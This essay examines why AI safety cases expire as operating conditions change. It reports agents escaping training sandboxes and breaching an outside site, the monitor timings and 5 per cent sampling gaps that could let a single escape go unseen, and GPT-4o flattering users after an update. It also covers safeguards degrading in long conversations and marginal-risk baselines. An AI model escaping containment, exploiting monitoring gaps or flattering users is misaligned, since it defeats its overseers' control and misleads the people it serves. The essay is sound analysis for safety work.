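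The result is therefore valid only until a more capable model enters training. OpenAI says more generally that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The September guidelines recommend testing the sandbox with early versions of the new model as training proceeds. Each version would then attack a sandbox that had held against a slightly weaker one.

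### Different safeguards at different stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It describes a different mix of safeguards for each stage. In research and training, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. When employees, and later customers, use the model for real work, it needs wider access, so the company depends more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

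This is a sensible way to allocate trust, but it means a condition can expire on a known date. "The model has no internet access" may be a sound premise during training, but it becomes false the day somebody gives the model a browser. Some of the evidence that the model behaves well comes from the sandboxed stage, and the model may behave differently once it can do more. At each safety review, reviewers therefore have to identify which earlier results depended on the restriction that is about to be removed.

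### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI has tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the activity recorded in July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if reviewing the alert and deciding how to respond had taken an hour, more than a day would have remained to stop the agents.

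OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent validation, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out. The replay also tested the monitor on a known incident. OpenAI's staff had spent months studying what these agents did, and missing it would have seriously embarrassed the company. The 30 hours probably run from the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and got past the network controls, although agents had reached an outside website almost two days earlier. That interval is for July's agents, and a more capable model might need far less time.

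The replay shows that the monitors would have detected the escape, but it can't show how people would have responded to an alert. The alert of 27 June led responders to the right test within the day, but the run continued.

The escape of 20 September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it in advance. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That is much faster than 12 days, but it is only one case, and the 18 minutes don't include the decision or the shutdown. The alert also didn't prevent outside contact, since the model reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard.

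Monitoring also has to catch behaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI's system first uses detectors that need little compute to look for suspicious patterns inside the model. The company is still evaluating whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag to a more careful reviewer, Diario TI reports. If the detectors missed a new behaviour, it would have to appear about 60 times for the reviewer to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A group of 1,200 agents on a message board would quickly produce that many examples, but a single escape by one agent would have a 95 per cent chance of never reaching the reviewer.

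## Chat assistants and the users they influence

A chat assistant can do harm without breaking into anyone's servers, because it can influence the person who is typing. That person then writes the next message, so the assistant's answers help to shape the requests that follow. Many safety tests leave this out. In a single-prompt test, the tester sends the model one message, grades the reply and moves on to the next message on the list. This holds three conditions fixed:

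- **The user's state of mind:** nobody reads the reply, so nobody becomes more trusting, upset or dependent because of it.
- **The length of the conversation:** every reply is the first one.
- **The independence of each request from earlier answers:** the next message on the list is the same whatever the model has just written.

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the question in a safety test is, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The tester chooses the input in a single-prompt test, but by the fiftieth message of a real conversation, the input depends partly on the model's earlier answers.

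The parcel company could enforce two of these conditions by having its assistant treat every question as a new conversation, and few customers' state of mind depends on a delivery. A general chatbot continues the same conversation from one question to the next, and people bring it much more personal problems.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

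In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI usually tested many such adjustments separately, combined them and then evaluated the combined model.

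OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job tomorrow, and the model produces a candid answer and a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. Three training changes each move five percentage points of weight from the main signal to the user ratings.

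| Changes adopted | Weight of the main signal | Candid answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.710 | 0.620 |
| One | 65% | 0.695 | 0.640 |
| Two | 60% | 0.680 | 0.660 |
| Three | 55% | 0.665 | 0.680 |

If each change were tested alone, the candid answer would win every time, but a model trained with all three changes would learn to flatter.

### Approval as both training signal and test

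Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to two versions, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance but no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although the company also checked answers about suicide and health. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

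The A/B test was a poor check on this update. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that the new training signal rewarded. If users tended to reward flattery, that would have affected the training and then made the result look like an improvement. In the full loop, users approve of agreeable answers, training makes such answers more common, users approve of the new model, and their ratings go into the next round of training. Like the hospital scores that changed their own data, the model would influence the evidence its developer uses to improve it.

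OpenAI established only parts of this loop. It knew that the update had added the ratings signal and made the model more sycophantic, and that users in the A/B test had liked the result. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may together have caused the shift and that user feedback had probably amplified it. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes retraining the model without the ratings signal, which would have tested the explanation most directly, or training on ratings of the sycophantic version, which was available for only a few days. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that user approval can mislead a developer once than that the effect grows with each round of training.

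OpenAI had first blamed its focus on short-term feedback, which did not account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that users like at first but soon find annoying, but a user who has become dependent on the assistant may stay satisfied for a long time.

### Five days in April

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to apply a partial remedy and five to apply a full one. That is quick compared with a dependence that develops over months,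 but too slow to help somebody whom the model encourages to do something reckless on Friday night.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to block launches over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes. Under these rules, testers' unease could block a launch, although OpenAI didn't specify how many testers had to be uneasy, or how strongly.

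The company also acknowledged that people now relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. A safety case that described typical use in early 2024 and was valid for two years would have been out of date well before it expired.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate. The model might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI was also looking for ways to keep the safeguards working when a person mentions suicide in one chat and later starts another.

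OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened or after how many messages. A toy calculation shows why a single-prompt test would miss it. Suppose a model's first reply has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful. Even if that chance stays the same for every reply, a longer conversation is more likely to include a harmful one. The last column shows what happens if the chance doubles after every 50 replies.

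| Replies in the conversation | At least one harmful reply, if the safeguards stay constant | At least one harmful reply, if they weaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 200 | 18% | 53% |

A single-prompt test gives the same result in both cases. Even a test with 50 replies couldn't tell them apart.

Conversation length is the easiest of the three conditions to control. A developer who has tested conversations of up to 100 messages could end every conversation at that point. OpenAI had already introduced a weaker measure, reminders that encourage users to take a break during long sessions. Users can ignore a reminder, so it can't justify holding the length fixed. With a strict limit, the user can still open a new chat, the model may remember the old one, and cutting off a person in distress could itself do harm.

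OpenAI has since reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). According to The Decoder, the company said the updated model was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI later gave models summaries of the safety-relevant context to help them recognise risks that only become clear over time. It reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant these summaries improved its measure of safe responses by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases involving suicide or self-harm.

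These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that models can handle long conversations better if the developer works on the problem. The summaries also add a new operating condition, because a mistake in one could affect the replies that rely on it. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy.

### Grading the whole conversation

Anthropic's post of 13 November 2026, which the press described as a research paper, gives recommendations from the company's own experience with safety tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes one of its examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure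 partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless on its own, and only together do they reveal a plan for a romance scam.

Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently every time. The model under test fails the whole conversation if it gives even one inappropriate reply. This rule is sensible for harms that a single bad answer can cause. But the score then depends on conversation length, as the calculation above shows, so a developer who uses the rule has to report how long the conversations were and compare models at the same length.

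Anthropic also criticises refusal rates, which measure how often a model declines to answer. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score on such a test but fail the people who most needed help. Counting unnecessary refusals as well partly fixes this. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) does so with an index of how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. But neither count shows whether someone in a crisis got the particular kind of answer they needed.

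The grader can cause errors too. Developers often use another AI model to grade the replies. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that such a grader may miss harmful information, favour longer answers or pass a dangerous reply because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking these graders against human experts.

### Changes in the user

A model's answers can get worse during a conversation even if the user stays the same, because the model responds to all the earlier text. The user can also change while the quality of the answers stays constant. They may start to trust the assistant more, for example, or talk to it instead of calling a friend. Getting the same mildly flattering reply every day might do a user no harm at first but a lot of harm by the hundredth day.

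A developer could measure these effects separately. It could measure the change in the model by asking it the same final question with and without the preceding conversation. It could measure the change in users by showing the same reply to new and long-standing users and comparing what they believe and do afterwards. The second comparison is harder, because people who keep using a chatbot for months probably differed from everyone else to begin with.

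Randomised studies deal with part of this difficulty. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week study in which researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Voice modes initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

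The last result is the most worrying, but it doesn't show that chatbots made people lonely. The researchers didn't randomise how much each person used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. The study also lasted only four weeks, and chatbot habits may last years. It is still better evidence about users than any set of prompts, because it observed real users.

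Users and assistants can influence each other. The same paper cites research in which chatbots mirrored the emotional tone of users' messages and tended to echo users' beliefs rather than the facts. OpenAI's August statement gives a potentially dangerous example, in which a person who hasn't slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock, and ChatGPT plays along out of apparent curiosity. Testing the assistant's response to that message in a single prompt can't show what would happen if the person spent a third sleepless night talking to it.

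### What simulated users leave out

Testing with simulated users takes modest resources and removes some of the fixed conditions, because the conversation can grow and each user message depends on the assistant's last reply. OpenAI has adopted tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

A simulated user is a model following instructions written by the developer. It can write that it feels lonely, but it has no sleep or friendships for the assistant to affect between sessions. If its instructions make it give up after two refusals, the test holds the user's persistence fixed. If its training has made it agreeable, it may accept good advice more readily than a real person in distress would. Running more simulations with the same instructions makes the result more precise but doesn't correct any of these assumptions.

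Developers can vary the instructions and report results for each type of user, but the test doesn't show how common each type is. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful reply in 20 per cent of conversations with people in an acute crisis and in 0.1 per cent of all others. If 1 per cent of conversations involve a crisis, the overall rate is about 0.3 per cent. If months of agreeable answers raised the share of crisis conversations to 3 per cent, the overall rate would more than double to about 0.7 per cent, although both test results would still be correct. The developer would need to monitor real use to notice the increase.

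### What short tests are good for

Single-prompt tests take little compute and are easy to repeat. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent with the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 2,300 graded items per version. If each item is a single reply, the developer can run the test after every update. If each is a conversation with 50 replies, the model has to produce about 115,000 replies, and somebody has to check that the simulated user behaved plausibly.

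Short tests also allow fairer comparisons, because every model gets the same questions. In a simulated conversation, the first reply changes what the user asks next, so two models may face problems of different difficulty. OpenAI used fixed tests to compare the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, and also uses them to check whether known faults return in later models.

Some evidence suggests that such comparisons between models carry over to real use. In a recent study, OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests underestimated the rate for those models. But models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. The ranking may change with the length of the conversation, however. In Cisco's tests of deliberate attacks on 15 models, the models ranked differently on single prompts than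 in longer conversations, and some did better in the longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any safety test what it measured and which claims that supports. For chat assistants, the answers might look like this:

| Safety claim | Can single-prompt tests support it? | Other evidence needed |
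|---|---|---|
| The new version gives fewer harmful replies to a stated set of opening messages | Yes | None |
| The model responds well when somebody first mentions suicide | Yes, for messages like those in the test | Expert judgement of what a good response is |
| The new version is safer than the old one in long conversations | Weakly | Conversations of the same length with both versions |
| The safeguards still work after 200 messages | No | Conversations of at least that length, including some with real people |
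| Using the assistant for months does not make people more dependent on it | No | Studies that follow users, with a comparison group |

Short tests can still refute some of the claims they can't support. If an assistant mishandles a plain statement of suicidal intent in the first message, the developer doesn't need to test 200 more messages to know that it isn't ready.

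## Other developers' models as the baseline for risk

Like users, rival companies respond to a new model. They study it, copy what they can and may bring forward their own releases. This matters for a common safety argument, in which a developer claims that a release is acceptable because it adds little to the risk from models that people can already use. The public bears both the baseline risk, which would exist without the model, and the marginal risk, which the model adds.

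The baseline is an operating condition because the safety claim depends on it and other people can change it. In the earlier misuse example, a safeguarded assistant added $120 million a year to the expected damage, compared with no assistant at all. If a rival then releases an equally capable assistant without safeguards, attackers will switch to it. Expected damage will rise to $300 million a year whatever the first developer does, so the first assistant's marginal risk will drop to zero. This happens even though the first developer has not made its assistant any safer and the public faces ten times the risk it faced before either assistant existed.

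### How small additions accumulate

Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model may add at most 10 per cent to the risk at the time of its release. If the risk starts at 100 and every developer uses its full allowance, the total reaches 100 × 1.1⁵, or about 161. The table compares this rule with two others.

| After release | Each adds 10% of the current risk | Each adds 10% of the original risk | All five share one 10% allowance |
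|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 133 | 130 | 110 |
| 4 | 146 | 140 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 150 | 110 |

Under the first rule, total risk rises by 61 per cent even though each developer meets its own limit. Freezing the baseline at its original value helps little if every developer still gets a separate allowance. Keeping the total down requires someone to count all the additions against a single limit. Five developers who split one allowance evenly could add only 2 points each, which would leave nothing for a sixth.

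A limit based on current risk also gives developers a reason to wait. A model that would raise the total from 100 to 130 exceeds a 10 per cent limit. Once other companies have raised the total to 120, the same model would raise it to 130, an increase of about 8 per cent, which is within the limit.

The increases in risk may not add up like this, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one good assistant. If all five models offer the same help, the first might raise the risk from 100 to 110 and the other four leave it there. Each developer can then truthfully say that its own model adds no marginal risk, since withdrawing it alone would change nothing, but withdrawing all five would bring the risk back to 100. Risks from accidents are more likely to add up, since they depend on how much work people hand over to all the models combined.

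### Baselines with a date

A developer can tie the baseline to a date so that a rival's later release cannot move a model back below a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has a threshold for models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for novel weapons based on whether a model can replace a rare human expert. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline.

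A baseline fixed at a past date becomes harder to use over time. A trial could limit its control group to the tools of 2021, but the participants may have spent years learning from chatbots. Eventually almost every new model will exceed the baseline, including models that only duplicate what others already offer. A fixed baseline is therefore good for deciding which models need safeguards, but it is a poor measure of how much difference one more release would make.

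### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a rule for changes in the baseline. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
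- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The conditions do constrain OpenAI, because it can't quietly lower its standards as soon as a rival misbehaves. But the third condition limits marginal risk without setting a numerical threshold. If several companies had the same clause, each could make an adjustment too small to matter by itself. Under the fourth condition, the least careful developer sets the level that everyone else has to beat.

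The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no such clause, but it doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework as well, so the clause may not last in its 2025 form.

A clause that permits a company to loosen its rules doesn't require it to, and OpenAI chose caution in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI says that its training pause after the September escape set it back competitively, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

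### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to make a promise about absolute risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls such promises "if-then commitments": if a model has a dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay if they aren't ready. These commitments don't depend on what other developers are doing.

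Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently on 8 July, without restoring it. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

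Anthropic's current policy considers both absolute and marginal risk. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss the absolute risk that remains from each threat. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, it must also compare its models and protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the report also needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose significant absolute risk even if their marginal contribution is small, an admission that a company relying on marginal risk alone could leave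 out.

Its promises to delay are much narrower than before. They cover only what the policy calls "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or are part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. For these models, Anthropic will delay as needed in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
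- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. It then has to match or exceed their protections.

That leaves a close race against careless rivals, where Anthropic makes no promise to delay and total risk is probably highest. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company commits to safety only when it is in the lead. The second promise makes this complaint a little too harsh, but the strong evidence it requires about every competitor will be hard to get when, as OpenAI says, a company doesn't know what standards the others apply.

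Anthropic can still do more than it has promised. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He described the training delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular danger.

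### How long a baseline lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer who says that attackers can't get comparable help elsewhere should therefore expect the statement to hold for a few months at most. The two-year validity period used as an example in the early work on frontier safety cases is about six times as long as the four-month lag.

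Anthropic's reporting schedule is also slow by this standard. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may be six months away, so a comparison with competitors could be seven months old when Anthropic replaces it. The policy requires earlier updates when Anthropic's own models become significantly more capable or more dangerous, but not when a competitor releases a model.

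Epoch AI's figure is for the lag in overall ability, and the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Companies also lack a shared way to measure how far apart their models are. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

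A safety case with an outdated baseline usually overstates marginal risk, because the real baseline has risen and the model now adds less risk than the case states. But it understates the total risk to the public, because it leaves out the latest releases.

The baseline can also fall if a rival adds safeguards to a closed model or withdraws it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A safety case that relied on the rival's model being available would then understate the marginal risk of the model it covers. An open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded is a more secure baseline because nobody can recall it.

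The four-month lag fails the independence test as well as the slowness test if closed releases help open-weight developers catch up. They could help through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a safeguarded closed model adds 0.1 units of risk a month, an open-weight model with the same abilities adds 1 unit a month, and attackers use the open-weight model as soon as it exists. The closed model's developer can release it now or wait a year, and no other company has a similar model.

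If the open-weight developers will catch up in four months regardless, releasing now adds 0.4 units over the year. If they can catch up only by learning from the released model, releasing now also exposes the public to the open-weight version for eight months, and adds 8.4 units in total. The marginal risk of the same release therefore differs by a factor of 21, depending on why the lag is four months. The actual figure is probably between the two, since open-weight developers also do their own research.

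### What restraint by one company achieves

Marginal risk is the right starting point for a company's own decision, because it measures what that decision changes. Sometimes a release even lowers the total. Suppose that a rival's coding agent causes two accidents per million tasks and a new one causes only one. If half the work moves to the new agent, accidents fall by a quarter. A regulator who banned every new model until the total was acceptable would block this improvement. (The gain disappears if better agents lead people to hand over a third more tasks.)

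Restraint may also achieve little when several companies can build the same thing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks a careful company can lower everyone's risk by publishing its safety methods and attracting staff who value them, which pushes competitors to follow. But he acknowledges that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

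That concession is a serious problem for marginal arguments. Anthropic defines them by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and a risk that a company's own release brings forward isn't unavoidable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's reply to Amodei, argues that Anthropic's racing induces other companies to race too, and that the safety practices it spreads are still far from adequate. Neither Amodei nor thezvi quantifies the acceleration, but a developer who treats rivals' release dates as given is in effect assuming that it is zero.

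A company deciding whether to release a model should therefore use marginal risk, but include the effect on its rivals. If it can't estimate that effect, it can at least report how large the effect would have to be to reverse the decision. Suppose the release in the open-weight example also has benefits that offset 2 units of risk. The release is then worthwhile only if the chance that open-weight developers depend on it is below 20 per cent.

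A government needs to know the total risk, not the marginal risk, to decide whether the public is safe enough, how much to spend on defences, or whether the whole industry should slow down. Someone with authority over more than one company has to make these decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to accept much of this. Anthropic says that third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations. OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious companies don't lose out, though it leaves open how anyone would enforce them.

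## Recording and watching the conditions a claim depends on

A rival's release can put a safety case out of date within months, but the developer will notice only if somebody has written down that the case depends on what rivals offer. Older industries have the same problem with their assumptions about pumps, pilots and maintenance budgets. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that many companies looked for a few general warning signs, such as a growing backlog of repairs, but decades of effort brought little progress. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposes looking instead at what the designers of each system assumed. She borrows some terms and ideas from a planning method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army.

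### From a hazard to a warning sign

Leveson defines a leading indicator as a sign that a safety assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that somebody must act to prevent an accident. Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Her method comes down to four steps, shown here for one assumption about TCAS:

1. **Find the assumptions.** A hazard analysis asks how a dangerous situation could arise and which controls prevent it. Each control works only if other things are true. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, a device that sends out data about the aircraft, so its designers assumed that every aircraft has one.
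2. **Act to keep them true.** Leveson calls these shaping actions. A country can require transponders in its airspace.
3. **Prepare for their failure.** These are hedging actions. Pilots can keep looking out for other aircraft in case one appears that TCAS cannot detect.
4. **Watch them.** Some changes are foreseeable, such as the arrival of drones in controlled airspace, and engineers can plan a response in advance. Other checks look for changes that nobody planned. For each indicator, the developer records the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it has failed. Named people are responsible for the check and the response.

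An assumption is easier to watch if it contains a number and a date. The TCAS designers assumed that traffic might reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 and would not exceed that for the next 20 years. Anyone can compare that figure with actual traffic, and because the assumption ran only to 2010, somebody would clearly have to review it by then.

Once an assumption is written down, someone still has to check that it holds. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002 when TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The designers of TCAS had expected pilots to follow it in such a conflict and airlines to train them to do so. Two controllers should also have been on duty. But the control centre had been breaking the staffing rule at night for a while, and the airline had long failed to give the training.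 Apparently either nobody was responsible for checking the training or whoever was responsible wasn't doing it. Leveson argues that the staffing and training failures could have served as warnings before the collision.

### Why Leveson distrusts likelihoods

Leveson prefers to judge an assumption by its vulnerability, meaning whether it could plausibly fail at any time in the system's life. A vulnerable assumption becomes a candidate for monitoring, and the severity of the possible harm determines its priority. Engineers often rank hazards by estimated likelihood instead and drop the least likely ones.

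Her first reason is that the estimates are often badly wrong. Battery trouble on Boeing's 787 was assumed to happen once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. Her second reason is that engineers tend to estimate likelihoods before they have worked out how a hazard could arise, and people judge an event unlikely when they can't think of a way for it to happen. A hazard dismissed at this stage may get no further attention until it causes an accident.

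Leveson accepts that plausibility can be seen as a stand-in for likelihood. She says engineers may safely ignore the assumption that no meteorite will hit an aircraft, a judgment based on this never having happened. Developers also cannot use her method to determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how often a condition fails as well as whether it can fail. It therefore seems best to use vulnerability to decide which conditions to record, and probabilities or conservative bounds to decide whether to deploy.

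### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, ties measurements directly to the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that, under the standard, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk meets the safety case's definition of acceptable. The developer has wide freedom to decide what "safe" means, but if a claim in the case turns out to be false, the vehicle may no longer count as safe even if nobody has been hurt.

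According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard requires safety performance indicators, which use fleet data to check whether the claims still hold, and countermeasures when a claim fails. For example, counting illegal passes of school buses tests the claim that a driverless taxi stops for them.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how such a measurement can update a risk estimate. An indicator in their scheme has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the time or number of events over which somebody counts. Their example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from images. If the network goes wrong, a backup mechanism should disengage it. The numbers are illustrative:

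1. The mechanism worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so the estimate of its reliability is 75 per cent.
2. The indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.
3. After launch, the operators want to use the runway more efficiently, so they let the network stay in control through larger deviations than the safety case allows.
4. Judged by the original requirement, the mechanism now fails in 4 of 10 operations. Combining these with the tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71 per cent.
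5. The four failures also suggest that runway markings are obscured more often than expected, so that estimate rises from 5 to 6.7 per cent.
6. With both changes, the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, an increase of 49 per cent.

The risk stays in the category "low", so a manager who reads only the category will see no change. When the operators then also relax the emergency braking, the estimate rises about tenfold, to 24 in 100,000. Even at that level, 1,000 taxi operations would have a 79 per cent chance of passing without an accident, so counting accidents would be a very slow way to discover what the operators had done.

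The indicator would often raise false alarms. If the mechanism still worked 75 per cent of the time, as in the tests, about 47 per cent of checks would find more than two failures in 10 operations and raise an alarm although nothing had changed. With 100 operations and a limit of 32 failures, false alarms would fall below 5 per cent, and the check would still detect a rise in the failure rate to 40 per cent more than nine times in ten. However, collecting the data would take ten times as long.

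### Where a case stops holding and when to look again

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks AI developers to define validity boundaries and re-evaluation triggers in advance. Validity boundaries state where the safety case stops holding, in terms of model version, deployment context and capabilities. Re-evaluation triggers are events that oblige the developer to reassess the case, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, a wider deployment or new information about threats. The paper also asks developers to collect operational data, including near misses, and use them to update the list of hazards and the estimate of remaining risk. Otherwise, it warns, even a well-constructed case "degrades silently".

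A safety case no longer applies once a boundary is crossed, while a trigger means that somebody has to check whether the case is still sound. If a company tested a coding agent for use by ten engineers, giving it to the whole company crosses a boundary. News of a new attack on similar agents is a trigger. For a condition that changes gradually, the trigger should come well before the boundary, so that the developer has time to act while the case still holds.

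### A register for a coding agent

Suppose the parcel company now rents a coding agent to help maintain its website. Its safety case claims that, for the next three months, the agent is acceptably unlikely to introduce a fault that exposes customers' addresses. Human reviewers check every change before an engineer releases it.

The register below combines Leveson's fields with the tests for fixed conditions. All its numbers are invented. *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar layout for British road safety, with an indicator, a supervisor and corrective actions for each assumption. The method also calls for thresholds, but the paper's sample table gives none. Without a threshold, the supervisor has to decide under pressure when an indicator is bad enough to act on.

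| | The agent cannot change the live website | The agent is no better at evading security than the tested version | Reviewers have time to check each change | Reviewers catch most faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Fixed | Bounded | Bounded | Modelled |
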